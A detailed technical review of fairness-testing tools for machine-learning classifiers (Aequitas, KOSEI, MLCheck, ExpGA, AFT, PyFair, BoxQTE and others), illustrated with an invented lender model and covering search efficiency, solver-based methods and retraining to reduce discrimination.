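| income −1 | 4, 5, 5 | 9 | no |
| income +1 | 6, 5, 5 | 11 | yes |
| savings −1 | 5, 4, 5 | 9 | no |
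| savings +1 | 5, 6, 5 | 11 | yes |
| region −1 | 5, 5, 4 | 10 | yes |
| region +1 | 5, 5, 6 | 10 | yes |

KOSEI's pass always finds four new discriminatory applicants. The random version of Aequitas finds about 2.3 on average in six steps from the same seed.

Part of the difference comes from repetition. If Aequitas returned to the seed after every step, six random picks would find only 2.7 different discriminatory neighbours on average, because some picks would repeat earlier ones. Trying all six neighbours this way would take 14.7 picks on average. The rest comes from drift, because Aequitas's walk often leaves the discriminatory band.

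The published code in *Aequitas Semi Directed Sklearn* runs the classifier on both versions of an input before it checks whether the input is already on the list, so repeated inputs take time without adding to the results.

### What a pass costs

An input with m non-protected attributes has up to 2m neighbours, two for each attribute. (An attribute at the end of its range has only one.) If the protected attributes have v combinations of values, each neighbour takes up to v model queries, so a pass takes at most

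2 × m × v

queries. For a single protected attribute with two values, that is two queries per neighbour.

| Example | Non-protected attributes | Neighbours | Versions of each | Queries per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented lender | 3 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Census data, gender protected | 12 | 24 | 2 | 48 |
| Census data, gender and race protected | 11 | 22 | 10 | 220 |

Aequitas usually takes 1,000 local steps per seed, or 2,000 queries when gender is the only protected attribute. The same number of queries would be enough for 41 full passes over the census attributes.

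### No probabilities to tune

In the directed versions of Aequitas, Udeshi and colleagues had to choose by trial and error how much each test should shift the probabilities. KOSEI has no such setting because it tests every attribute in both directions instead of predicting which to try.

KOSEI's disadvantage is that it can't skip tests that are unlikely to find discrimination. If only 3 of a seed's 24 neighbours were discriminatory, a perfect guide would save 21 tests. Aequitas is far from a perfect guide, though, because it learns one preferred direction per attribute for the whole domain. For the lender, the right direction for income depends on where the applicant is in the band, and KOSEI always finds it because each pass tries both directions.

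### Whether new finds become seeds

If KOSEI searches only around its original seeds, the lender's applicant leads to four discriminatory inputs. Searching around those four produces eight more if every new discriminatory input also becomes a seed. This second round takes 24 tests, 9 of which repeat earlier ones, but a tool that records what it has tested can skip the repeats.

If left to run, this second version would find all of the lender's discriminatory combinations, because single steps connect them. For example, from an applicant with income 5 and savings 5, the search can raise income to 6, lower savings to 4, then raise income to 7, staying in the band throughout. Starting from one seed, it would reach the other 189 discriminatory combinations after testing 359 combinations in total. A random walk of 359 steps would land on discriminatory combinations only about 70 times, including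 repeats.

Unlike the random walk, the spreading search can't pass through non-discriminatory inputs to reach other discriminatory ones. With a one-point bonus for group 1, the classifier discriminates only when income and savings add up to exactly 11. Starting from income 5, savings 6 and region 5, KOSEI would find the same income and savings in the other nine regions and then stop, having found 10 of the 100 discriminatory combinations. Any single change to income or savings ends the discrimination, and KOSEI would not continue from a non-discriminatory input. Aequitas's published algorithm does continue, so it could lower income to 4, find no discrimination, then raise savings to 7 and find discrimination again.

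Changing two attributes at once would also cross that gap, but it requires testing many more inputs. With 12 non-protected attributes, an input has 24 neighbours that differ by one step in one attribute and another 264 that differ by one step in each of two attributes.

### What the limit cuts off

A search that spreads from one discriminatory input to the next needs a limit, because a real classifier may have millions of connected ones. The order in which the search visits these inputs affects the final list only if there is a limit. Visiting the oldest finds first keeps the search close to the original seed and covers that area thoroughly, while visiting the newest first lets it travel further but leaves many neighbours untested.

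If the search reaches its test limit partway through a pass, it can skip the attributes that come last. With four tests per seed and the order income, savings, region, the search around the applicant in the table above would find two discriminatory neighbours and never change region. In the reverse order, it would find three. For the lender with a one-point bonus, only changes to region succeed, so the first order would find nothing around any seed. Choosing attributes at random also misses neighbours, but it doesn't skip the same attribute every time.

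*RobustFair* (2023), a later tool that uses gradients, explicitly orders the attributes in its local search. It perturbs the non-protected attributes in descending order of the absolute value of their partial derivatives. The search runs for the user's iteration limit or the number of non-protected attributes, whichever is lower. On Bank Marketing, which has 16 attributes including the protected one, age, that allows at most 15 iterations. If the user sets a lower limit, the search skips the attributes with the least influence.

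KOSEI could not safely use that order, because the least influential attributes are often the best ones to change when the aim is to keep an existing difference between two decisions. ADF favours them for this reason. In the one-point example, sorting by influence would put region last, and a tight limit would exclude the only steps that work. But putting region first would fill the results with applicants who differ only in region, which the lender ignores.

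### The missing results

Chen et al. and Mamman et al. describe KOSEI but don't give its datasets, models, baselines or results, so their accounts can't be used to check the efficiency claimed in the paper's title.

With 12 non-protected attributes, a single pass of KOSEI can find at most 24 discriminatory inputs per seed. In the ADF experiment, Aequitas averaged 189 per seed in 1,000 steps on the census data with gender protected. To match that total, KOSEI would also have to search around the discriminatory inputs it finds. A single pass could still be more efficient. Aequitas needed about five steps per discriminatory input, and KOSEI would beat that rate if at least 5 of the 24 neighbours were discriminatory.

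Mamman and colleagues list the three measures that studies of individual discrimination mostly use: the number of test cases generated, the share of them that are discriminatory (the hit rate), and the time taken to generate them. The hit rate alone can mislead. On the lender, one pass has a hit rate of 67% but finds only four applicants, while the full spreading search has a hit rate of 53% and finds 189. A useful comparison would start both tools from the same seeds, allow them the same number of model queries and count each discriminatory input once.

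A full first pass around each seed measures the share of its neighbours that are discriminatory, which would also help explain Aequitas's low hit rates for some classifiers. The results could show whether discriminatory neighbours are rare or the walks moved too far from their seeds.

### Combining KOSEI with CGFT

CGFT changes how Aequitas finds its seeds, and KOSEI changes what it does with them, so one tool could use both. *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* similarly presents I&D as a replacement for the seed selection in any existing tool. Mamman and colleagues treat CGFT and KOSEI as separate changes to Aequitas and mention no tool that combines them.

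In the example of the lender with a one-point bonus, KOSEI can't get from one pair of income and savings values to another, so it needs a seed for each of the ten discriminatory pairs. The set of 100 tests that covers every pair of values supplies one for each. If new finds become seeds, the local search reaches all ten regions from each original seed and finds all 100 discriminatory combinations after testing 352 of the 1,000 in the domain. A hundred random draws would include only 6.3 of the ten pairs on average, so the same local search would find about 63 discriminatory combinations. If KOSEI made only one pass around each original seed, the covering set would lead to just 20 finds in total, because all ten of its seeds are in region 1, which is next to only region 2.

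The combination would also end the variation between runs that Perez Morales and colleagues criticised. CGFT removes this variation only from the global phase. If the starting inputs and the order of attributes were fixed, and the classifier always gave the same output for the same input, every run would produce the same list.

But a local search finds nothing if the global search provides no seed to start from. When the lender gives its two-point bonus only in region 7, the covering set yields no seed, although the spreading search would need only one to find all 19 discriminatory combinations.

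## Solvers, genetic search and surrogate trees, 2020 to 2025

Anyone who can read the invented lender's rule can use a little algebra to work out which applicants are discriminatory, without starting from a seed. A black-box tester can't read the rule, but can query the model often enough to fit an approximate copy and then analyse that. Sharma and Wehrheim (2020), in *Automatic Fairness Testing of Machine Learning Models*, called this verification-based testing (VBT) and applied it to discrimination with their tool, fairCheck. In *MLCheck*, Sharma, Demir and colleagues (2021) extended it to any property that a tester can write in a small specification language, and tried it on security and knowledge graphs as well as discrimination.

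### Asking a solver for a violating pair

The copy is a surrogate model, which in MLCheck is a decision tree or a neural network. With a tree, the method works like this:

1. Query the tested model on many inputs and fit the tree to its answers.
2. Write every path through the tree as a logical condition.
3. Make two copies of these conditions. They share all the non-protected attributes, differ in a protected one, and must lead to different decisions.
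4. Give everything to Z3, a constraint solver, which returns a pair of inputs that meets the conditions or establishes that no such pair exists.
5. Run the tested model on the pair. If the decisions differ, record it. If they don't, the surrogate was wrong there and needs retraining.

Suppose the tree has recovered the lender's rule exactly. For applicants with income 6, its paths amount to this:

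| Savings | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | refuse | refuse |
| 4 or 5 | refuse | approve |
| 6 to 10 | approve | approve |

The solver might return savings 4 and region 1, and two queries to the lender's classifier would confirm the discrimination. SG also combines a tree with a solver, but its conditions describe where one decision holds. In this method, one set of conditions covers both versions of the applicant, so every solution is discriminatory under the surrogate.

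Step 5 removes false alarms but can't reveal discrimination that the surrogate tree misses. A tree fitted to a few hundred decisions might never split on group, which matters for only 19% of applicants. The solver would then prove that the surrogate doesn't discriminate, even though the lender does.

Sharma and Wehrheim report that fairCheck was more effective than earlier fairness testers. In Sharma and colleagues' tabulated comparisons, MLCheck had the largest count in 10 of 12 rows, although they write that it did so in all but one. Its run time was similar to that of the specialised tools.

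### Spreading out the solver's answers

A solver stops at the first solution. To get a second one, the tester has to exclude the first, but the solver can still return the same applicant in region 2. Ten solutions could therefore all have income 6 and savings 4.

VBT-CT, by Kitamura, Zhao and Toda, deals with this by requiring the answers to have t-way coverage. It covers only the part of the input domain that the surrogate marks as discriminatory, whereas CGFT covers the whole domain. For the lender, 101 tests can include every pair of values that occurs among discriminatory applicants. If the surrogate is exact, all 101 will be discriminatory, compared with 19 of the 100 tests in the pairwise set for the whole domain. VBT-CT was a proof of concept, and the experiments showed only that the combination is feasible.

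VBT-X, from the same group, uses hash-based sampling. This usually means adding random conditions that each hold for about half of the solutions, for instance that the sum of certain binary digits is even. Four such conditions would reduce the lender's 190 discriminatory combinations to about a dozen, scattered across the band. A new set of conditions would produce a different dozen. The group reports that VBT-X improved the testing ability of plain VBT by a factor of 2.92 on average.

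### ExpGA: breeding discriminatory inputs

Solvers are slow, and Fan, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Explanation-Guided Fairness Testing through Genetic Algorithm*, did without one. Their tool, ExpGA, keeps a population of inputs and lets the more promising ones multiply:

1. Take records from the dataset and use LIME to rank the attributes by their influence on each decision. Keep a record as a seed if the protected attribute ranks high enough.
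2. Give every input x in the population a fitness score.
3. Draw a new population of the same size from the old one, choosing each input with a probability proportional to its fitness.
4. Apply crossover, which swaps a run of neighbouring attributes between two inputs.
5. Apply mutation, which gives each non-protected attribute a small chance (0.05) of changing to a similar value.
6. Flip every input, record the discriminatory ones and return to step 2.

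The fitness score is

fit(x) = |P(x′) − P(x″)|

where x′ and x″ are versions of x with opposite protected values, and P is the probability that the model assigns to a given class.

ExpGA's fitness score measures how much the flip changes the predicted probability, whether or not the decision changes. An applicant whose probability of approval goes from 0.70 to 0.90 has a fitness of 0.20 but gets the loan either way. One whose probability goes from 0.49 to 0.51 has a fitness of only 0.02, although the flip changes the decision and the input counts as discriminatory. ExpGA therefore favours inputs where the protected attribute has a large effect, and relies on crossover and mutation to bring some of them to the decision boundary. It also needs probabilities, because if a lender reports only its decisions, every input has a fitness of 0 until the search finds a discriminatory one.

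Crossover can move an input much further than Aequitas's single steps. For example, one of the invented lender's discriminatory applicants has income 6, savings 4 and region 3, and another has income 2, savings 9 and region 8. Swapping their regions produces two new discriminatory applicants, but swapping their savings produces two applicants who are not discriminatory, with income and savings totalling 15 and 6.

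Fan and colleagues gave each tool an hour and averaged 30 runs. These are the results for the census data with gender protected, with hit rates in brackets:

| Model | ExpGA | Aequitas | SG | ADF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 141,049 (28.7%) | 1,797 (2.1%) | 871 (12.3%) | 24,974 (21.5%) |
| Random forest | 156,259 (56.9%) | 1,210 (2.1%) | 595 (5.5%) | – |
| Support vector machine | 145,226 (18.1%) | 386 (0.4%) | 0 (0%) | – |

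On the neural network, ExpGA found 78 times as many discriminatory inputs as Aequitas. It tested 5.7 times as many inputs in the hour, and each was about 14 times as likely to be discriminatory. ExpGA, which does not use gradients, also found about four times as many discriminatory inputs as ADF across the six neural network experiments. SG had a higher hit rate in a few cases, including both experiments with a random forest on German Credit, but found fewer discriminatory inputs there.

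Most of the benefit seems to come from the genetic search. When Fan and colleagues kept the same seeds but replaced the genetic search with random exploration, no hit rate exceeded 6% and each discriminatory case took six times as long to find. The seeds are also chosen fairly loosely. Fan and colleagues set the required rank so that about a fifth of records would qualify. For the census data, the protected attribute only had to rank among the top seven of thirteen.

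### I&D: seeds from a second model

*Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances* describes I&D, a method that picks better seeds for tools such as Aequitas from existing records. I&D changes the protected attribute in every training record but keeps the recorded outcomes. It then trains a "chiral" model, with the same structure as the original, on the changed records. When the two models disagree about a record, I&D flips that record's protected attribute to check whether the record is discriminatory.

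If the lender's records show a two-point bonus for group 1, the altered records show the same bonus for group 0. The two models then disagree about exactly those applicants whose income and savings add up to 10 or 11. (For an attribute with many values, such as age, I&D substitutes random values. This mostly destroys the link between age and outcome, so the second model should largely ignore age.)

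I&D then tries to vary the seeds. It calculates SHAP values, which divide a prediction into contributions from each attribute, groups the discriminatory records by these values and takes seeds from each group in turn. According to the SHAP values, records in different groups are discriminatory for different reasons.

On average, 41.5% of 1,000 seeds chosen by I&D were discriminatory, compared with 4.1% of random seeds and 11.2% of seeds chosen by clustering the data. The benefit depended on the tool that used them:

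| Tool | Average finds with its own seeds | Average finds with I&D |
|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | 123 | 3,225 |
| SG | 371 | 415 |
| ADF | 3,621 | 4,228 |
| EIDIG | 3,097 | 4,285 |

With I&D, Aequitas improved by a factor of 26 and almost matched the original ADF. The other three had less room to improve because they already took their seeds from clusters of records and could improve poor seeds in their global search.

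The second model may not be necessary. For an attribute with two values, a tester could flip it in every record and keep the records whose decision changes, which takes one extra prediction per record. The experiments compare I&D with random and clustered seeds but not with this simpler method. Training a second model of the same structure also requires the training data and settings, which an outside tester rarely has.

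### AFT: sampling paths instead of solving for pairs

*Approximation guided Fairness Testing through Discriminatory Space Analysis* (2024), by Zhenjiang Zhao, Takahisa Toda and Takashi Kitamura, returned to surrogate trees. Like fairCheck, their tool, AFT, fits decision trees to the tested model, but it generates test cases by sampling paths of the trees.

The lender example shows why this can take so little computation. A tree that reproduces the lender's rule exactly can split first on income, then on savings, and on group only where group matters, which requires 37 leaves. For each of the ten incomes, two of these leaves differ only in group and have opposite decisions. The two leaves for income 6 cover savings of 4 or 5 in any region, so they supply 20 discriminatory applicants. The ten pairs together supply all 190, and every test drawn from them finds discrimination.

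Suppose each application also includes a branch number from 1 to 1,000, which the lender ignores. The domain grows from 2,000 inputs to two million, but the tree still has 37 leaves, and the same ten pairs now cover 190,000 combinations. The size of the tree depends on how complicated the rule is, so a simple rule remains easy to analyse even when it applies to many inputs. The work is in making the queries needed to fit the tree and in confirming each find.

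A tester can notice when the tree marks too many combinations as discriminatory, but not when it marks too few. If the tree placed the cutoff for group 1 at 9 instead of 10, it would mark 27 pairs of income and savings, of which only 19 are discriminatory. The tester would notice the 70% hit rate. If the tree placed the cutoff at 11, it would mark only ten pairs. Every test would succeed, and the tester would have no sign that 90 discriminatory combinations were missing.

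Zhao and colleagues report that AFT was 3.42 times as efficient as ExpGA and that the cases it found were 1.16 times as diverse. According to the code repository, toda-lab's *AFT*, they tested a logistic regression, a random forest, a decision tree and a neural network on each of the census, German Credit and Bank Marketing datasets, for twelve models in total. The documented command for rerunning the experiments can run AFT, VBT, VBT-X and Themis, but not ExpGA, so it doesn't reproduce the main comparison.

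### PyFair: following the branches of a network

Many neural networks contain a kind of branch. A ReLU neuron passes on its input if the input is positive and otherwise outputs zero, so a run through the network amounts to a series of yes-or-no conditions, one per neuron. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* introduced PyFair, which explores these conditions with concolic testing, a form of symbolic execution. PyFair reverses the network's own conditions in the way that SG reverses those of its surrogate tree, which SG's designers built because they saw no branches to follow in a neural network.

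PyFair first joins two copies of the network into a "dual network". Both copies receive the same non-protected attributes, but each receives its own values for the protected ones. The dual network outputs 1 if the copies make different decisions and 0 otherwise, so any input with output 1 is a discriminatory pair. fairCheck's two sets of solver conditions work the same way, but PyFair duplicates the tested model itself and therefore needs the network's weights.

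That access can give a stronger result, a proof that the network has no discriminatory inputs. PyFair proves this if it works through every feasible combination of conditions and the output is always 0. The proof covers the network as PyFair encodes it, so rounding errors in the real software could still produce exceptions.

With one protected attribute, a simpler version of the search for a single pair, starting from individual records, found a discriminatory input in 23 of 25 networks, compared with 19 for Fairify, an earlier verifier. Repeated random samples had found no discrimination in four of the Bank Marketing networks. With several protected attributes, the dual network found a pair in 15 of 17 networks.

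Proving that no pair exists was much harder. The experiment used five small networks made fair by cutting every connection from the age input, so age clearly had no effect on their output. PyFair completed the proof for only two of them within its 30-minute limit, one in 40 seconds and the other two seconds before the limit. Each additional neuron can double the number of combinations to explore.

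A search that finds no discriminatory inputs is also weak evidence that none exist, unless the search was exhaustive. On one German Credit network, the single-record version tried 1,500 starting points and found none, and the dual network found none either, but Fairify found one.

### BoxQTE: measuring all of the discrimination in a tree ensemble

Tree ensembles, which add up or average the outputs of many trees, are easier to analyse exhaustively. Zhao, Toda and Kitamura (2025), in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles*, use the fact that each tree cuts the input domain into rectangular boxes. Where boxes from all the trees overlap, they form a smaller box in which the ensemble's output never changes. Their tool, BoxQTE, proceeds as follows:

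1. A solver finds two boxes with different decisions that an input could move between by a flip.
2. BoxQTE calculates which part of the first box can reach the second in this way. Every input in that part is discriminatory.
3. The solver excludes the pair and looks for another, until none are left.
4. BoxQTE adds up the sizes of these parts, counting any overlap once.

The result is the exact prevalence of discrimination, which earlier tools could only estimate. If the calculation stops early, BoxQTE still gives lower and upper limits on it.

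The invented lender's rule can be written in this form. Nine single-split trees can count the points for income, nine more the points for savings, and one can add the bonus for group 1. Together they divide the domain into 200 boxes, because the rule does not use region. Nineteen pairs of boxes differ only in group and have different decisions. Each pair covers ten regions, which again gives the 190 combinations.

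Zhao and colleagues trained ensembles of 50 small trees on five datasets and let four black-box tools search each one for an hour. BoxQTE first measured the discrimination and then drew a million inputs at random from the discriminatory part of the domain:

| Data and protected attribute | Prevalence | BoxQTE | BoxQTE's time | AFT | ExpGA | Themis | SG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 0.36% | 1,000,000 | 30 s | 94,328 | 6,801 | 91 | 309 |
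| Bank, age | 8.17% | 1,000,000 | 106 s | 155,892 | 6,942 | 2,257 | 1,744 |
| COMPAS, race | 2.85% | 31,658 | 36 s | 15,754 | 105 | 1,140 | 98 |
| COMPAS, gender | 1.46% | 8,118 | 35 s | 3,793 | 319 | 1,678 | 113 |
| Credit, age | 0.04% | 999,987 | 32 s | 66 | 1,930 | 12 | 29 |
| Credit, gender | 2.19% | 999,997 | 36 s | 142,362 | 45,311 | 2,455 | 649 |
| Law students, race | 0.09% | 999,999 | 230 s | 0 | 18,481 | 75 | 0 |

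(The paper's own table has "age" in the two race rows, but the run times are the ones it gives elsewhere for race.)

In the three remaining experiments, on race and gender in the census data and gender in the law student data, BoxQTE showed in under a tenth of a second that no discriminatory inputs existed. Presumably none of the trees splits on those attributes.

Zhao and colleagues calculate that BoxQTE found 12.2 times as many discriminatory inputs as AFT, but that factor means little because it depends on their choice of a million samples. Ten million would have produced a larger factor. BoxQTE also uses the structure of the trees, while the other four tools use only the model's outputs. The COMPAS rows are more informative because a million draws produced only 31,658 distinct discriminatory inputs for race and 8,118 for gender, which must be nearly all that exist. Measured against those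 totals, AFT found about half of the discriminatory inputs in an hour.

The exact prevalence also shows that Themis's low counts reflect a slow program more than a weakness of random sampling. On Bank Marketing, one random input in twelve is discriminatory, so Themis would have drawn about 27,600 inputs to find 2,257 discriminatory ones. That is eight draws a second if it ran for the full hour, and a model of 50 small trees can make predictions far faster than that.

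AFT beat ExpGA in five of these seven experiments and found about five times as many inputs in total. But AFT found none in the law student data, where ExpGA found 18,481, and ExpGA found fewer than Themis in both COMPAS experiments. None of the black-box tools is reliably the best. A tester who ran only AFT on the law student model might have concluded that the model was fair.

BoxQTE can also apply a broader definition of discrimination, in which the two people may differ slightly in other attributes and only decisions made with enough confidence count. Zhao and colleagues tested it against CegarQuant, their adaptation of methods for neural networks, which keeps dividing the domain until a solver can show that a region contains no discrimination. BoxQTE finished all 25 measurements within ten minutes, while the three versions of CegarQuant each finished between five and nine of them. But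 the number of boxes typically grows exponentially with the size of the ensemble, so BoxQTE may not be able to handle much larger models.

AFT's failures suggest another use for the method. Zhao and colleagues point out that a single tree often can't capture a complex model, and propose fitting an ensemble as the surrogate and running BoxQTE on it. This would show a black-box tester everywhere the surrogate discriminates, but the tester would still have to check each case on the model itself.

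## Retraining on the inputs found, 2018 to 2026

The standard way to remove the discrimination found by testing is to add some of the discriminatory inputs to the training data and train the classifier again. Aequitas included a module for this in 2018, and work on most of its successors included a similar retraining experiment.

### The retraining loop in Aequitas

Udeshi and colleagues expected that adding every input would fail. The search concentrates on discriminatory regions, so its finds don't resemble the real training data and would distort it. Their Algorithm 5 therefore starts with a small share:

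1. Pick a random percentage p between 1 and 2.
2. Draw discriminatory inputs at random from the list, equal in number to p% of the original training records.
3. Add them to the original training data and train a new classifier.
4. Estimate the prevalence of discrimination in the current classifier and in the new one, by random sampling.
5. If the new estimate is lower, keep the new classifier and return to step 1 with the next interval (2 to 4, then 4 to 8, doubling each time). Otherwise stop and return the current classifier.

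The loop also stops if p exceeds 100. Each round starts from the original data, so the added inputs don't accumulate. With about 32,000 census records, the first round adds 320 to 640 inputs and the fifth adds 5,120 to 10,240.

| Classifier | Prevalence before | Prevalence after | Reduction | Inputs added, as a share of training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair SVM | 3.86% | 2.89% | 25% | 15.6% |
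| SVM | 0.33% | 0.12% | 64% | 26.9% |
| Neural network | 0.39% | 0.28% | 30% | 23.7% |
| Random forest | 8.84% | 6.68% | 24% | 32.4% |
| Decision tree | 0.48% | 0.027% | 94% | 10.6% |
| Ensemble | 7.73% | 6.06% | 22% | 28.3% |

Retraining reduced discrimination by an average of 43.2%, with 22.9% more data. The decision tree and the SVM raised that average considerably, since the other four reductions were between 22% and 30%. The random forest and the ensemble, which discriminated most, were among the least improved. After retraining, the random forest still discriminated on about one input in 15.

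### Whether improvement is guaranteed

The module can't guarantee a reduction in discriminatory inputs, although Udeshi and colleagues write that it does. If the first round doesn't lower the estimate, the loop returns the original classifier unchanged. Even with exact estimates, the algorithm could guarantee only that discriminatory inputs don't increase.

If retraining did not change the prevalence, the two estimates would still differ by chance, and the loop would accept the new classifier about half the time. It can also accept a worse one. The published 95% interval for the original SVM runs from 0.14% to 0.51%. If both estimates were that uncertain, a classifier whose true prevalence had risen from 0.33% to 0.40% would have about a 30% chance of getting a lower estimate than the original. The loop can also end too early, because one unlucky estimate at 2% stops it before it reaches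 20%.

Still, most of the reported reductions are too large to be due to chance. The intervals before and after retraining don't overlap for five of the six classifiers, and for the SVM they only touch, at 0.14%. Judging by the shares of data added, every classifier also appears to have passed at least four rounds in a row.

However, a lower prevalence doesn't mean a better classifier, since a lender that refuses everybody never discriminates. Quan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Global Search*, saw something similar with a different repair method, which trains a network to do its task while hiding the protected attribute. On German Credit and COMPAS, the repaired networks gave every input the same output. None of six testing tools found a discriminatory input in them, but their accuracy had fallen to 67% and 53%. Udeshi and colleagues don't report the accuracy of their retrained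 classifiers.

### Which of the two answers is right

A training record needs both a description and an outcome, but a generated input has only a description. The classifier can't supply the outcome, because it gives conflicting answers for the two versions of a discriminatory input. Suppose an applicant to the invented lender has income 6 and savings 4. Labelling both versions "refuse" would teach a new model to drop the bonus, while labelling both "approve" would teach it to give everyone the bonus. Either label reduces the discrimination, but the choice affects who gets a loan.

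Udeshi and colleagues treat labelling as outside the scope of their work. They suggest a majority vote among several classifiers but don't say how they labelled the inputs in their own experiment.

Voting works if the discrimination is specific to one model, but classifiers trained on the same records may all have learned the same bias. Three models trained on the lender's past decisions would probably all learn the bonus, so the vote would be to refuse the group 0 applicant and approve the group 1 applicant. Adding those labels to the training data would reinforce the discrimination. To avoid this, both versions of the applicant need the same label.

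When a discriminatory pair consists of a real record and a generated one, CausalFT, the tool described in *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing*, copies the real record's label to the generated one. Both records then have the same label, but that label may itself be the result of discrimination.

### ADF and EIDIG

ADF and EIDIG both add a random 5% of their finds to the training data, after relabelling them by majority vote, according to *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*. The extended ADF paper, *Automatic Fairness Testing of Neural Classifiers through Adversarial Sampling*, compares networks retrained on the finds of three tools, averaging five repetitions:

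| Data and protected attribute | Prevalence before | Reduction with Aequitas's finds | Reduction with SG's finds | Reduction with ADF's finds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census, age | 10.88% | 63% | 78% | 79% |
| Census, race | 9.75% | 28% | 29% | 37% |
| Census, gender | 3.14% | 26% | 39% | 47% |
| Bank, age | 4.60% | 63% | 56% | 74% |
| Credit, age | 27.93% | 50% | 53% | 57% |
| Credit, gender | 7.68% | 40% | 39% | 49% |

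The average reductions were 45.1% for Aequitas, 49.1% for SG and 57.2% for ADF. ADF's larger reduction may be due to the number of inputs it added. If the 5% samples came from the runs in the paper's main comparison, Aequitas supplied about 300 inputs for census age and ADF about 12,800. The 300 inputs reduced the prevalence by 63% and the 12,800 by 79%, so most of the benefit came from a small number of inputs.

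On German Credit, 5% of the discriminatory inputs ADF found for age would be about 11,700 inputs. The ADF experiment used 600 credit records, so generated applicants would outnumber real ones by almost 20 to 1. According to *Enhanced Fairness Testing via Generating Effective Initial Individual Discriminatory Instances*, retraining may not help when labels assigned by vote outnumber the original data.

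For EIDIG, Zhang and colleagues report that retraining reduced discrimination by 80.03% "with a limited accuracy loss". Quan and colleagues later also measured a small loss. Across five datasets, retraining on the inputs EIDIG found lowered average accuracy from 80.4% to 79.9%. Accuracy fell most on German Credit, by 1.7 percentage points, and rose by 0.2 points for the census network.

### Searching the retrained models again

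The result also depends on how the retrained model is tested. Fan and colleagues retrained classifiers with discriminatory inputs found by ExpGA, adding a number equal to 10% of the dataset's size, and then retested the inputs ExpGA had originally found. More than 97% were no longer discriminatory, and the classifiers' accuracy barely changed.

Retraining can shift discrimination to other applicants instead of removing it. Suppose the invented lender finds every applicant whose decision changes when their group is flipped, labels them all "approve", and retrains. The new model's cutoff is two points lower for both groups. Applicants whose income and savings add up to 10 or 11 now get a loan in either group, so all 190 combinations found earlier pass the test. But flipping the group now changes the decision when the sum is 8 or 9, which creates 150 new discriminatory combinations that only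 a new search or random sample would reveal.

PyFair, the solver-based tool from *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models*, searched census networks already retrained with ADF and EIDIG, with race, age and sex protected. Retraining had reduced the sampled prevalence of discriminatory inputs from 9.33% to 2.61% with ADF, and to 1.00% and 1.24% with two versions of EIDIG. PyFair still found a discriminatory pair in every retrained network, taking between four and seven hours for each. This was to be expected, because even at a prevalence of 1.00%, the 100 rounds of 100 draws used to measure it would have turned up about 100 discriminatory inputs. The reductions in prevalence are therefore more informative than PyFair's finding that some discrimination remained.

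Quan and colleagues tested whether retraining against one tool also protects against others. They added EIDIG's finds to the training data, then searched the retrained networks with six tools. One was their own GRFT, a black-box tool that combines a genetic global search with a random local search. Another was LIMI, the tool from *Latent Imitator*. These are the average numbers of finds across five datasets:

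| Tool used to search | Original networks | Retrained on EIDIG's finds | Reduction | Trained on flipped records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EIDIG | 150,700 | 35,200 | 77% | 840 |
| ADF | 146,600 | 46,200 | 69% | 980 |
| NeuronFair | 138,700 | 24,000 | 83% | 2,010 |
| ExpGA | 13,300 | 6,600 | 51% | 620 |
| LIMI | 11,400 | 4,800 | 58% | 1,420 |
| GRFT | 305,800 | 147,100 | 52% | 7,220 |

(The ExpGA and LIMI averages for the original networks leave out experiments with no finds, so their reductions are slightly overstated.)

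Retraining also protects against other tools, but unevenly. The number of discriminatory inputs found fell by 69% to 83% for the three gradient-guided tools and by only about half for the three black-box tools. A developer who checked the retrained networks with EIDIG alone would overestimate the improvement. On COMPAS, however, five of the six tools found more discriminatory inputs after retraining, including EIDIG, whose count rose from 257 to 744.

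The ADF experiments on online comments also suggest that inputs found by different methods are partly interchangeable for retraining. In two cases, the researchers retrained networks on inputs found by three other methods, one of them a variant of ADF, and tested the networks on a separate set of discriminatory inputs found by ADF. For a network trained on Wikipedia comments, between 63.4% and 67.5% of that set stopped being discriminatory, compared with 64.2% after retraining on inputs found by ADF.

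### Accuracy and gaps between groups

Retraining on the inputs found with CausalFT, which uses a causal analysis to guide existing tools, reduced accuracy more clearly. On one of its two neural networks, retraining lowered the share of generated inputs that were discriminatory by 17 to 29 percentage points, and accuracy fell by up to 5.8 points. For logistic regression, the share fell by about 8 points and accuracy by just over one.

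For that network, retraining on inputs found by the underlying tool alone gave most of the benefit. On the census data with gender protected, the share fell by 21.4 points with CausalFT's inputs and by 18.1 points with the underlying tool's. Accuracy fell by 5.2 and 2.3 points respectively, so the extra 3.3-point reduction came with a further 2.9-point loss of accuracy. For logistic regression, the share fell by 8.1 points with CausalFT's inputs but by only 1.6 points with the underlying tool's. All these tests used CausalFT to search the retrained models, which may favour models retrained on inputs it found.

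Retraining also narrowed the gaps between groups. For the same census network, the gap in favourable decisions between men and women shrank by 4.1 points, and the gap among people who deserved a favourable decision shrank by 8.4 points. *Latent Imitator* reports average improvements of 9.86% in the gap in favourable decisions and 28.38% in a related measure of error rates, after adding discovered inputs equal to 30% of the dataset. But its direct retraining brought no improvement on German Credit.

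Retraining can also reduce the accuracy lost to a stricter repair. *FETA* (2022) combines retraining on counterexamples with a prediction procedure that guarantees fair answers. Retraining alone reduced violations on every dataset with negligible loss of accuracy, but gave no guarantee for the whole input domain. Applying the guaranteed procedure to the original network lowered accuracy by up to 8.3%, compared with 1.5% after retraining.

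### Flipping the training records instead

Quan and colleagues also report results for a much simpler repair that needs no search. It copies each training record, flips the copy's protected attribute and keeps the recorded outcome. GRFT found about one-twentieth as many discriminatory inputs in networks trained this way as in networks retrained on the inputs EIDIG found. Average accuracy was 79.1% with the flipped copies and 79.9% with EIDIG's inputs.

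This repair also requires no invented labels. Suppose the lender's records contain two applicants with income 6 and savings 4, one refused in group 0 and one approved in group 1. The flipped copies add a refusal in group 1 and an approval in group 0. Each group now has one refusal and one approval, so knowing the group no longer helps to predict the outcome. The new model may approve or refuse such applicants, but it has no basis in the data for treating the groups differently.

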